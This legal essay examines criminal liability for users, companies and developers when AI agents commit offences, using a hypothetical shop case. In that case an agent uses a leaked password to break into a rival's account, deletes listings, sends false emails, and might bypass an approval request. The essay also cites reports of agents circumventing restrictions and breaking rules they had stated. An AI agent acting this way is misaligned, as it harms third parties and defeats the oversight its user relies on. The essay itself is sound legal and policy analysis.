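After a run, the user should look at the record of the agent's actions and not just its summary, which may be false. It is usually enough to check which accounts the agent signed in to, whom it wrote to, what it paid for and what it deleted.

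Reporting is more delicate, because people generally have no duty to report their own offences and an apology to the rival could become evidence against the seller. If the damage is serious, the sensible order is to stop the agent, save the log and speak to a lawyer, then tell the rival and the marketplace quickly enough for them to limit the loss. Deleting the log would be a bad mistake, because destroying evidence can itself be a crime, and the seller would be doing it knowingly.

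### The shop case with supervision

Suppose the seller had taken these steps. Instead of "get my shop to the top of the rankings by Friday", the prompt reads: "Improve the titles, photographs and prices of my listings. Sign in only to my own shop. Do not contact customers or other sellers." The agent can edit the seller's listings and spend up to £50 on advertising. It has no email account, and any new login needs approval.

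The agent still comes across the leaked password at one in the morning. It asks for permission to sign in to the rival's shop, and the request waits until the seller wakes up. The seller refuses, reads the log, and reports the leak to the marketplace. There is no break-in, and customers receive no false emails. The drawback of this arrangement is that the seller may not be first by Friday.

The safeguard could fail. Anthropic has reported agents that worked around restrictions, and this one might find a way to sign in without triggering the approval request and delete the listings. The seller would not have wanted this or known about it. They may have been aware of a small risk, but it would be hard to call that risk unreasonable when they had taken the obvious precautions. They also would not have fallen far below what a reasonable person would do. The rival might still have a civil claim,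 but a prosecutor would have very little basis for a charge.

If the seller had let the agent write the product descriptions and one of them was false, the seller would need the due diligence defence to the misleading sales offences. Records of the limits and checks on the agent would be most of the evidence.

Suppose the approval request reads "Sign in to continue?" without naming the account, and the seller taps yes. The tap counts against the seller only if they recognised the rival's shop, or suspected the truth and chose not to look. An approval request protects the user only by informing them, so a vague one records consent from someone who knew little about what they were approving.

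### Approving without reading

Human approval works badly when there are too many requests, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Experts can also stop checking a machine properly. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82% to less than half. Psychologists call this tendency to go along with a machine "automation bias".

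A mammogram is much harder to judge than a request to log in to another shop, so users of agents may do better than these figures suggest. But the radiologists were concentrating on one image at a time. The Law Commission mentions many cases in which lawyers cited court decisions that an AI system had invented, even though checking that a case exists is easy and is part of a lawyer's professional duty.

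How the law treats an unread approval depends on the offence. Suppose the log shows that the seller approved a login to the rival's account at 14:07. On its own, that entry would seem to prove that the seller knew about the login. If the log also shows 300 approvals that afternoon, most within a second of the request, the seller can plausibly say that they had not read this one. That is a good answer to an offence requiring knowledge, but it is less helpful against a charge of negligence. It could even support a charge of recklessness, if the seller realised that they had stopped reading and knew that the agent could do serious harm without that check.

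Courts may not readily excuse a lapse on the ground that everybody's attention wanders. Vasquez's lawyer said of the crash that "it was not a question of if but when", and she was convicted anyway. But she was being paid to watch one road, and a lapse could kill someone. Hörnle asks what society can realistically expect of people who supervise machines whose decisions they cannot follow. Failing to meet a standard that hardly anyone could meet for a whole afternoon would be a poor basis for finding a gross departure from reasonable care.

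The practical solution is to have the agent ask for fewer approvals. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 300 requests a day, each takes 20 seconds to read properly, and one is a request to log in to somebody else's account. Reading them all would take 100 minutes, and a user who reads one in ten at random has a 10% chance of catching the login request. If the user instead lets the agent edit their own listings freely, blocks logins to all other accounts, and is asked only about payments and messages, there may be 12 requests left. Those take four minutes to read, and the user no longer has to spot the dangerous login.

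### Whether it is safer not to look

Many offences require knowledge, and a user who checks an agent's work carefully will learn about its misconduct. A cautious user may therefore seem safer not checking. Hörnle raises a related worry about machines that monitor their users. If courts presume negligence whenever somebody ignores a warning, they may hold people with a monitoring system to a higher standard than people doing the same thing without one. A seller who turns on alerts could then be worse off than one who never did.

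Checking what an agent has already done carries almost no risk of making the user guilty of it. A guilty mind must coincide with the act, so if the seller reads on Tuesday about Monday's break-in, that knowledge affects only their liability for what they do from then on. If they stop the agent, there is no later act or omission that the knowledge could make criminal.

Suppose four sellers have agents that used a supplier's password on Monday and will enter a rival's account on Friday unless somebody changes the settings. Anna reads Monday's log, stops the agent and removes its access to other accounts, which prevents Friday's break-in. Ben reads the log and changes nothing. Reading it has put him in legal danger, because on Friday he is knowingly running the risk. Carla notices an odd message from the supplier, suspects what happened and decides not to open the log. She may be wilfully blind,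 and she is also aware of a risk, so she is little better off than Ben. Dev suspects nothing and doesn't look. He has a good defence to any offence that requires awareness, but Friday's break-in still happens, and he could be liable for offences of negligence or strict liability.

A user is therefore legally better off not checking on the agent only if they would have let it carry on whatever they found. Anna is also in a better position than Dev, because there is no second crime to investigate. This assumes that she can fix the problem. If she restarts the agent and it finds another way into an account, the prosecutor will point out that she knew what it did on Monday. But recklessness requires that taking the risk was unreasonable, and removing the agent's access is evidence that she took the risk seriously. If the repair had already failed twice, restarting the agent would be much harder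 to defend.

A careful user's records also give a prosecutor more to read, and an innocent remark such as "it did it again!" can look bad in court. That risk is a reason to act on what the records show, not to stop keeping them after a problem appears, which would look worse.

### Official standards for oversight

A court deciding what a reasonable user would have done may look at standards that governments have written for other purposes. The best known is the European Commission's *Article 26*, a provision of the EU AI Act on "deployers" of high-risk AI systems. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. The definition quoted by VDE, a German engineering association, excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity.

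Article 26 requires these deployers to follow the system's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. This goes beyond *Miller*, because the duty to stop can arise before the deployer realises there is a danger.

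These duties do not apply yet because amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the article itself. Raising a shop's ranking is not among the main high-risk areas that Cooley names, so the seller would probably have none of these duties even after 2027.

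Singapore's framework is closer to the facts of the shop case because it is about agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published it in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations. It recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data before it starts, and deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also warns about automation bias and recommends training the people who use agents. Most of this matches the steps derived from the mental elements above, though the framework is meant to promote good management rather than to help users avoid criminal guilt.

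Neither the Singapore guidance nor Article 26 defines a crime. Ignoring the guidance is not in itself illegal, and a breach of Article 26 would not prove that a deployer intended, knew or foresaw anything. The standards are most useful as evidence in negligence cases, or when a court must decide whether a risk was reasonable to take. Even then, a court should hesitate to judge a person who sells handmade lamps by rules written for hospitals and banks.

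Following a standard is no defence to a crime that the user chose to commit. If the seller knowingly approves a login to the rival's account, trained staff, complete logs and a perfectly working approval system do not excuse them, and the system's record of the approval is evidence against them.

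## When the user is a company

Suppose the seller in the shop case is a retail company with 400 staff and a turnover of £50 million, rather than one person. A marketing assistant types the same sentence, and the agent does the same things overnight. A company can be guilty of most offences, but it has no thoughts of its own, so for any offence that requires a guilty mind, a court needs a rule about whose thoughts count as the company's.

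### Respondeat superior

US federal courts use a rule called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), under which a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The US Supreme Court approved the rule for criminal cases in 1909, after a railway company had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The Court saw no good reason why companies should not be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents", by which it meant human agents (quoted in Horder, 2025, *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*).

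It does not matter how senior the employee is or whether they disobeyed orders. If the marketing assistant had told the agent to break in, hoping to win sales, the retailer would be guilty of hacking even if its directors had forbidden it. Prosecutors soften the rule by choosing which companies to charge. The US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* lists factors for that choice, including how widespread the wrongdoing was, the company's history of misconduct and the value of its cooperation.

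Some American courts also add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved a jury direction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. If one employee of the retailer knows that the agent has found a file of other shops' passwords, and another knows that it tries every password it finds, a court might treat the company as knowing both facts. But the main American hacking offence requires an intention to break in, and knowing those facts is not the same as having that intention. The employees' combined knowledge also does not include what is recorded only in a log that nobody has read.

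### The directing mind and the senior manager

English judges rejected this approach for offences that require fault. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), Lord Morris said, "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others." A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The branch manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that his failure was not Tesco's own, because he was too junior to represent the company.

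Under the resulting rule, only a person who was the company's "directing mind and will", in practice usually a director, could make it guilty. Directors of large companies seldom handle the details in which crimes occur, so the rule made those companies hard to convict. Even a director's guilt might not be enough. Horder quotes a judge in a case against Barclays who said that a company does not necessarily know and approve what one of its directors knows and approves.

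The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added senior managers to the people who could make a company guilty, but only of specified economic crimes. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, extended the rule to all offences. An organisation now commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is "an individual who plays a significant role" in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them.

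This extension matters for AI agents because hacking was not one of the specified economic crimes. If the retailer's head of online sales now tells an agent to get into a rival's account, the retailer may be guilty of computer misuse along with the manager. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026), a guide for lawyers, points out that good compliance procedures are no defence. Horder had objected to the same feature of the 2023 rule. A company could be convicted of fraud because one manager ignored the board, even if the board had sincerely forbidden it.

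It is not always clear who counts as a senior manager. The head of online sales probably does if online sales are a substantial part of the business, but the marketing assistant plainly does not. Horder gives the example of somebody who runs a firm's IT, whom the definition may cover even though they mainly follow rules that others set. In many companies, that person would set up the agents.

### When software replaces the employee

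Each of these rules attributes a human being's guilt to the company. If an employee used the agent to commit a crime, the agent makes little difference. But if nobody at the company intended, knew or foresaw anything, there is no guilt to attribute. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019) explains that respondeat superior defines a company's state of mind by its employees' states of mind, and that an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state. English law is at least as clear, because "an individual" in a statute means a human being. An agent might do most of a senior manager's work, setting the retailer's prices, buying its stock and writing to its customers, but it would not be a senior manager. The Law Commission's example of a system that lies to investors raises the same problem.

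Suppose a human assistant sends deceptive emails to win customers for the retailer. In the United States, the company is guilty of the assistant's fraud. If the company replaces the assistant with an agent that sends the same emails, and no employee suspects anything, the company is not guilty of fraud, even though the customers lose as much money and the company makes as much. Thomas (2021), in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, argued that respondeat superior captures too little misconduct as well as too much. Thomas was writing about companies in general, but replacing staff with agents makes the argument more persuasive.

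The company can still be liable in some such cases, because people decide what an agent can access, which safeguards to use and when to stop it, and any of them may have been reckless. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, as Mukherjee and Chang recount, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. That was a decision not to prosecute, not a court ruling. Prosecutors did have human decisions to examine, since Uber's staff had made choices about the car's safety systems.

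### Treating the agent as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating some algorithms as employees for liability purposes. An algorithm would qualify if a company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for what the algorithm did as if a human employee had done it.

The retailer would probably qualify as the agent's employer, because it sets the agent's task, grants its access, can stop it and profits from its sales. The developer might qualify too, since it controls the model and earns money from the agent's use. That would not rule out the retailer, because a temporary worker can also answer to two businesses.

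The guilty mind is a more serious problem. Calling the agent an employee may make the deletions the company's act, but a court would still have to find intention or knowledge somewhere. It would have to treat the agent's apparent purpose as real, or at least as enough to convict a company. This is less troubling than attributing the same purpose to a sleeping shopkeeper, who could go to prison, because a company is already a legal fiction and faces mainly fines. But a fraud conviction still labels the company as dishonest, and its owners and staff bear much of the cost.

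Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls the proposal "an elegant repair" but objects that it ignores the company's structure, culture and precautions. Under the proposal, a retailer that tested its agent for months would be as guilty as one that did nothing. The same is true under respondeat superior when a human employee commits the crime, so the objection applies to the whole American rule.

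American judges created respondeat superior and could in theory extend it to AI agents, but they seem unlikely to do so soon, given the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's Assistant. English judges could not extend the senior-manager rule to AI agents without ignoring the word "individual".

Mukherjee and Chang make a less drastic proposal, which is to use an agent's features as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would be evidence of their intent, its predictions of their foresight, and its safeguards of their care. The safeguards are useful evidence because somebody chose them. The pursuit of goals is much weaker evidence because almost every useful agent pursues goals, including the agents of honest retailers.

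### Failure to prevent fraud

Under British law, a company can also be convicted when no one senior is guilty. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it or, in some cases, its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The 400-person retailer is therefore covered. Most shops are not covered, since Horder notes that only about 8,000 of the 5.5 million businesses in the UK in 2022 had 250 or more employees.

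The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office's official guidance on the offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), sets out six principles for these procedures: commitment from the top, risk assessment, proportionate measures, due diligence, communication, and monitoring. According to the guidance, a court will rarely find it reasonable to have done no risk assessment.

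In the shop case, the offence could cover the emails but not the break-in, because hacking is not one of the listed frauds. It would cover lies about the rival as well as lies about the retailer's own products, if they amounted to fraud. According to the Home Office, a fraud that disadvantages a competitor can count as benefiting the organisation.

### Whether an AI agent can be an associated person

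The Act defines an associated person as an employee, agent or subsidiary of the organisation, or anyone else who performs services for it or on its behalf. The definition covers only a "person", so it excludes AI agents. This is true even of an AI agent that can order stock and accept a supplier's terms, although the Home Office describes an agent as typically anyone with authority to enter into contracts for the organisation. Another company can be an associated person, as in the Home Office's example of a bank that provides clearing services for another bank.

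Even if "person" were read to include an AI agent, that would not be enough to make the company liable, because the associate must commit a fraud offence, which an AI agent cannot do, and must intend to benefit the organisation. If no court has convicted the associate, prosecutors must prove the fraud, including any dishonesty it requires, to the criminal standard in the case against the company.

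A prosecutor might try naming the developer as the associate. The Home Office distinguishes people who provide services to a company, such as its outside lawyers, from those who provide services on its behalf. A developer that only licenses software to the retailer seems to provide services to it, while one that runs the retailer's customer service might be acting on its behalf. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer committed fraud, and a developer that knew nothing of the emails has not committed it.

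The offence therefore requires a dishonest human or company. The table assumes that whoever knew the emails were false wanted to win customers by letting the agent send them.

| Who knew that the emails were false | Is the retailer guilty of fraud in US federal law? | Is it guilty of fraud in England? | Is it guilty of failing to prevent fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head of online sales, a senior manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it had reasonable procedures |
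| The marketing assistant | Yes | No | Yes, unless it had reasonable procedures |
| Nobody | No | No | No |

WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) gives an example of a human link. An AI system drafts a stock market announcement stating that a company has won a profitable contract. The finance director knows that nobody has signed the contract but approves the announcement, hoping to raise the share price, and expects to blame the software if anyone complains. The law firm considers it largely irrelevant that the mistake began with the AI, because investigators would ask what the director knew when approving the announcement.

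That seems right, but WilmerHale goes further and suggests that an employee who understands AI's limitations and approves a statement without checking it may have been dishonest. Knowing that AI makes mistakes is weak evidence of dishonesty by itself, since most people who use AI know that. The suggestion is more convincing if something in the draft looked wrong and the employee approved it anyway.

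It would be risky for a company to try to avoid liability by having no human reviewer who could approve a lie. If a senior manager removed the review while suspecting that the agent would lie, the company could be guilty of an offence for which recklessness is enough, such as making false statements to investors. The company would also lose evidence of reasonable procedures, which it would need if an employee turned out to have known about the lies.

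Procedures written for staff may not work well for agents. *Artificial Insider* (2026), an article about insider trading by AI, notes that people face moral pressure and the threat of punishment but AI systems do not. Training and disciplinary rules will therefore not deter an agent, though they may deter the employees who use it. WilmerHale recommends keeping a record of where the company uses AI, making a senior manager accountable for risky uses, checking statements against their sources before release, and retaining prompts and drafts. It also recommends reviewing the risks whenever a model changes significantly. The Home Office says companies typically review their risk assessments every two years, by which time an agent may be running on a different model.

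### Finding intention in a company's systems

The Australian law professor Elise Bant argues that a court can infer what a company intends from its systems and processes, as it might infer a person's intention from their conduct. Under this theory, known as systems intentionality, the court need not find a guilty employee. Horder summarises the argument as allowing a court to find that the company intended wrongdoing and did not just carelessly tolerate it.

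The High Court of Australia discussed the idea in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online courses to students who paid with government loans. Recruiters earned commission for signing people up. The college used to phone new students to check their enrolments, and it withdrew students before they owed anything if they had never taken part. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards to increase revenue, although it knew the risk that recruiters would enrol people who were unsuitable or did not understand what they were signing.

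The High Court upheld the finding that this system was unconscionable under Australian consumer law. One of the judges, James Edelman, drew on Bant's work when he discussed the college's state of mind. But the result did not depend on the theory, because unconscionable conduct does not require intention and the college's managers knew about the risks. The case was also civil, so the court did not decide whether a prosecutor could use a company's systems to prove intention in a criminal trial.

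Australia's federal Criminal Code already lets a prosecutor prove a company's intention or recklessness by showing that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach. But the Code also requires an "employee, agent or officer" to have carried out the outward part of the offence. That again raises the question of whether software can be an agent in the legal sense.

If a criminal court accepted Bant's approach, a retailer that behaved like the college would be most exposed to liability. Suppose the retailer's agents need approval for new logins, which slows sales. The company abolishes the rule after two agents have asked to enter rivals' accounts. A court could infer that the company was prepared to accept break-ins in exchange for faster sales. This looks more like recklessness than intention, though the case for intention would be stronger if the company noticed repeated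 break-ins and did nothing. A single break-in that an agent improvised overnight is weak evidence about the company's systems.

Horder is sceptical of theories like this because a bad practice in one department may run against everything else the company does, and it would then be unfair to label the whole company an intentional offender. Horder also argues that a system is a continuing state of affairs, whereas an offence such as fraud requires a particular act at a particular time. An agent's log does record particular acts, such as a delete command at three in the morning. The system might then be evidence of the company's intention, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the delete command was the company's act. Horder thinks good systems work better as a defence, which is their role in the failure-to-prevent offence.

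### The executive who approved the agent

American courts can sometimes convict an executive for a company's offence without proof that the executive took part in it or knew about it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats and mice in its Baltimore warehouse, and found more evidence of them after Park had received a warning. Park said he had left the problem to dependable subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences under the same doctrine for two executives whose company's eggs had made people ill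 with salmonella.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies mainly to food, medicines and some environmental offences. It does not remove the intent or knowledge requirements of other statutes, so a prosecutor could not use it to convict the retailer's chief executive of wire fraud or of hacking the rival's account.

It could apply to an executive whose company let an agent control something covered by those laws. Suppose a food company's agent manages its refrigerated warehouses and saves electricity by letting the temperature rise at night. If the company ships spoiled food, the executive in charge of the warehouses could be guilty without having known what the agent was doing. Authority over the warehouses matters more than approval of the agent. Prosecutors might have a good case against an operations director who had never heard of the agent, but they would have a poor one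 against a purchasing manager who signed the software contract and had no power over the warehouses.

Britain has no general equivalent. Many statutes make a director guilty of the company's offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, and some, such as the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, add neglect. The Law Commission's 2022 options paper, *Corporate Criminal Liability*, discusses both kinds of provision and whether consent or connivance should be enough to make a director guilty of a failure-to-prevent offence. Parliament did not adopt that rule for the new offence of failure to prevent fraud, and the Home Office says a manager who merely failed to prevent a fraud is not personally liable under it. Where neglect is enough, a director who approved an agent without asking what it could control might be guilty, but the prosecutor must first prove that the company committed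 the offence.

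## Whether the law should change

The shop case can leave a liability gap. If the seller suspected nothing, a court cannot convict anyone of the break-in, although a human assistant who did the same would be guilty of hacking.

American law probably also lets off the seller whose agent had used a supplier's account the month before, because the CFAA, the main federal hacking statute, requires intentional access. And a company can escape a fraud conviction if no employee knows about its agent's false emails. These cases need separate treatment because punishing a seller who knew what the agent had done before is much easier to justify than punishing one who suspected nothing.

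### Krook's count

Krook tries to show how large the gap is with five scenarios: an agent that goes beyond a lawful task, a user who orders a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a team of agents. Each scenario has four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and a human worker whom the agent hires), which gives 20 outcomes. Krook finds that the party is clearly liable in one outcome (the user who orders a crime), that liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and that the party is not liable in nine.

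The table sorts these outcomes by party. It reproduces Krook's totals by counting "unlikely" as dependent on state of mind and "very unlikely" as not liable.

| Party | Clearly liable | Depends on state of mind | Not liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AI agent | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Developer | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Hired worker | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Krook concludes that reform is clearly needed, but the count of nine "not liable" outcomes exaggerates the problem. Five of the nine belong to the agent, which no court could convict in any scenario. Without the agent, four outcomes out of 15 are "not liable". One of those is the user who escapes because the police cannot identify them, and changing the mental element of an offence would not help with that. The count also covers each party separately, so the agent adds one to the nine even when there is no gap in the law, as when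 a user orders a bank robbery and is guilty of it.

The most important outcome for the shop case is the one where a user's agent goes beyond a lawful task. In Krook's example, the user types "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that the user is not liable because they did not intend a crime, but lack of intent rules out only offences that require intention. A user who had already seen the agent invent investment returns, and ran it anyway, might be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness. Krook discusses recklessness and strict liability later, as reforms, although users can already commit offences of both kinds. This user's liability therefore depends on the offence and on what they knew, so the unidentified user is the only one in the table who always avoids liability.

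### Harm without a conviction

Krook argues that a crime for which nobody is responsible is unjust to the victim and to society, and that without liability there is no deterrent. The Law Commission replies that the law already leaves some harm without liability, and that what matters is whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory, given the purposes of civil and criminal liability.

One of the Law Commission's examples shows why some gaps may be acceptable. A household robot injures a baby while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Its makers had designed it to recognise people and avoid harming them, followed every applicable standard, and seen no such accident in an enormous number of tests. The Law Commission thinks the injury might still be foreseeable, because a robot that moves around a home may hurt a child somehow. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they may not have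 breached any duty. In that case a civil court would not make them pay for negligence, and it would be strange to send somebody to prison on the same facts.

This is a good answer for the seller who suspected nothing, but it does not explain why a seller who knowingly took an unreasonable risk should go free. It also barely addresses how the gap may grow. When a human assistant commits a crime, somebody is usually guilty, and the threat of punishment discourages other assistants from doing the same. If AI agents take over this work, the same harms may continue with fewer people for the law to deter.

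### Liability without proof of intent

Krook would make users, and the workers whom agents hire, strictly liable for commonly known risks. For example, if agents became known for inserting security flaws into software at random, a user who then ran one would be liable for the results, even without knowing of the risk. The best argument for this rule is that it removes the advantage of staying ignorant and gives everyone a reason to be vigilant.

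As with recklessness, the main difficulty is deciding how precisely to describe the risk. If the risk is that agents sometimes break rules, almost every user would be guilty of almost anything an agent did, even after taking every sensible precaution. If the risk is that a particular product tries other people's passwords, few members of the public will know of it, and the rule would add little to negligence.

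Krook's keeper's liability, adapted from the Animals Act, would apply to users who knew their agent was dangerous, perhaps because it lacked safeguards. This is easier to defend, because a user who knows an agent is dangerous can decide not to run it. However, Krook accepts that an agent with no history of misbehaviour may still misbehave, in which case its user would not be liable. Gervais and Nay also point out that, unlike an animal, an AI system is shaped by the choices of identifiable people. A rule copied from animal law could therefore make users answer for dangers that a developer had built in.

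Krook also proposes an offence of jailbreaking, which means bypassing the safety limits a developer has put on a model. The offence would still require a guilty mind, because the user would have to bypass the limits knowingly. Krook cautions that it could burden people who jailbreak models for research. It would not cover the shop case, because the seller used the agent as supplied.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin favour objective standards of conduct. According to Gervais and Nay's summary of Ayres and Balkin's 2024 essay, the law can deal with entities that have no intentions either by ascribing an intention to them or by requiring reasonable behaviour. Under an objective standard, a court would not have to work out what anybody was thinking. It could compare the seller's precautions with those of a careful user.

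Requiring reasonable behaviour or ascribing an intention works well in civil cases. In criminal law, requiring reasonable behaviour means punishing negligence, which is not enough for most serious offences. Ascribing an intention would be worse, because a careless seller would be convicted of a deliberate crime. Since 1967, English juries have not had to presume that people foresee the natural consequences of their actions, and ascribing intentions to users of agents would bring back much of that presumption.

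### Blaming the nearest person

The main objection to lowering the mental requirement is that it is unjust to punish people who are not culpable. A conviction condemns a person as well as taking their money or liberty, and a seller who had no reason to suspect a crime does not deserve that.

Punishment may also fall on whoever was closest to the harm instead of whoever had control. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company. A seller controls an agent's task and access, while the developer controls its training and many of its safeguards. The Law Commission similarly notes that a healthcare provider using an AI system for diagnosis can stop using it but may have had little control over its design. Product liability law aims partly to place responsibility on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

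Supporters of wider liability can reply that punishment changes behaviour. If users were guilty regardless of what they knew, they would have a strong reason to choose safer agents and give them less access. The law already treats people who sell food or medicines this way.

They can also point to the user's choice to delegate. The seller chose to leave an agent running overnight and would have kept the profits if it had worked. Gervais and Nay note that in contract and tort, people who delegate more discretion usually bear more of the risk of how others use it.

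The argument from delegation is a good reason to make the seller pay for the damage but a weaker reason to convict the seller, because choosing to delegate a lawful task is different from choosing to commit a crime, and Gervais and Nay themselves want criminal law to remain a backstop. Deterrence is also limited, because someone who has never imagined a break-in will not take precautions against one. A simple, well-publicised rule about what access to give an agent might help. If a legislature wanted strict liability, a due diligence defence like the one in British consumer law would keep much of the deterrent effect while protecting careful users.

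### Punishing reckless use

Gervais and Nay suggest offences modelled on endangerment. A person who knowingly exposed others to substantial and unjustifiable danger by deploying an AI system without adequate control would be guilty even if nobody was harmed. This approach is attractive because it punishes a choice the defendant made with some awareness of the risk.

The strongest objection is that nobody knows exactly what "adequate control" means. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that too broad an offence could discourage innovation, and want to limit the offence to high-risk settings. If it covered lost data or lost sales as well as death and serious injury, it could make criminals of many people who leave agents running overnight. An offence limited to high-risk settings, such as finance and healthcare, would probably not apply to a shop.

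Congress could make a narrower reform to address the weakness in American hacking law, by making it an offence to run an agent while reckless about whether it will break into somebody's computer. The seller whose agent had already used a supplier's account could then be guilty, but not the seller who suspected nothing. This seems the easiest extension of criminal liability to justify, because it requires the same awareness as other offences of recklessness and covers a harm the law already treats as serious.

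### Bills in 2026

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill, appears to go some way in this direction. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, put it forward at about the time of a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators at the hearing as wanting to hold both the makers and the users of advanced models liable, so "operators" may well include ordinary users.

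According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, the bill would amend the CFAA to make operators liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

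That description doesn't make clear what state of mind the operator must have. If operators must know that damage will follow, the bill would do little about the seller with the troublesome agent, who knew only that another break-in might happen. If recklessness is enough, that seller could be guilty. A seller who suspected nothing would probably not be guilty on either reading.

The bill would be stricter with developers, since "should have known" is a negligence standard. This partly addresses the concern about blaming the nearest person, because developers have more control over what their agents can and will do. But almost any capable agent could hack something, so that requirement would exclude few developers. Their guilt would depend largely on whether a jury thought their safeguards were reasonable, which is a rather uncertain basis for a prison sentence while standards are still developing.

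The bill also faces political resistance. Hawley's support for new AI regulation is at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Two state proposals would do less about users like the seller. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for technology companies when people use their AI products to facilitate crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026). Forkast adds that companies could be criminally as well as civilly liable for failing to deal with known loopholes in their systems. A Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure that people cannot avoid criminal responsibility just because they used AI to commit a crime (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026).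 But a user who deliberately orders a crime is generally guilty already, and removing AI as an excuse would not establish a guilty mind in a user who had none.

### Agents that obey the law

Another approach is to prevent the break-in rather than decide whom to punish for it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to design agents that obey those duties. Such an agent would refuse to break the law even if its user told it to or would benefit from it. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when that serves the user's interests.

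People who build or use henchmen could face fines or civil claims. In the most sensitive settings, especially government, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it followed the law. The best argument for the proposal is that it protects the victim. If the agent in the shop case had refused to use the leaked password, the rival would still have its listings, and nobody would need to ask what the seller had foreseen. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, whereas older proposals often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code.

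However, an agent may understand a rule and still break it. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, agents often wrote down a rule before breaking it. An ordinary seller also has no practical way to check whether an agent reliably obeys the law, so a duty to use only agents that do would require official or independent approval. O'Keefe and colleagues do not demand perfect obedience to every law, and they are unsure whether their requirements are justified outside high-stakes settings. Those requirements might therefore not apply to a shop's marketing agent.

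### Sanctions against the agent

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2024 that the law should punish the AI system itself, under a regime separate from criminal law. They argue that a system which weighs costs and benefits could respond to a penalty even though it cannot deserve blame. The law could then try to deter the system that chose the unlawful act, without convicting a person who had done nothing wrong.

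Krook doubts that penalising the AI system itself would work. If the authorities penalised one running copy of a model, its user could open a new session. If they penalised the whole model, they would also restrict copies that were not involved in the offence. Gervais and Nay add that any financial penalty would in practice fall on the developer or the deployer, so the law might as well address them directly.

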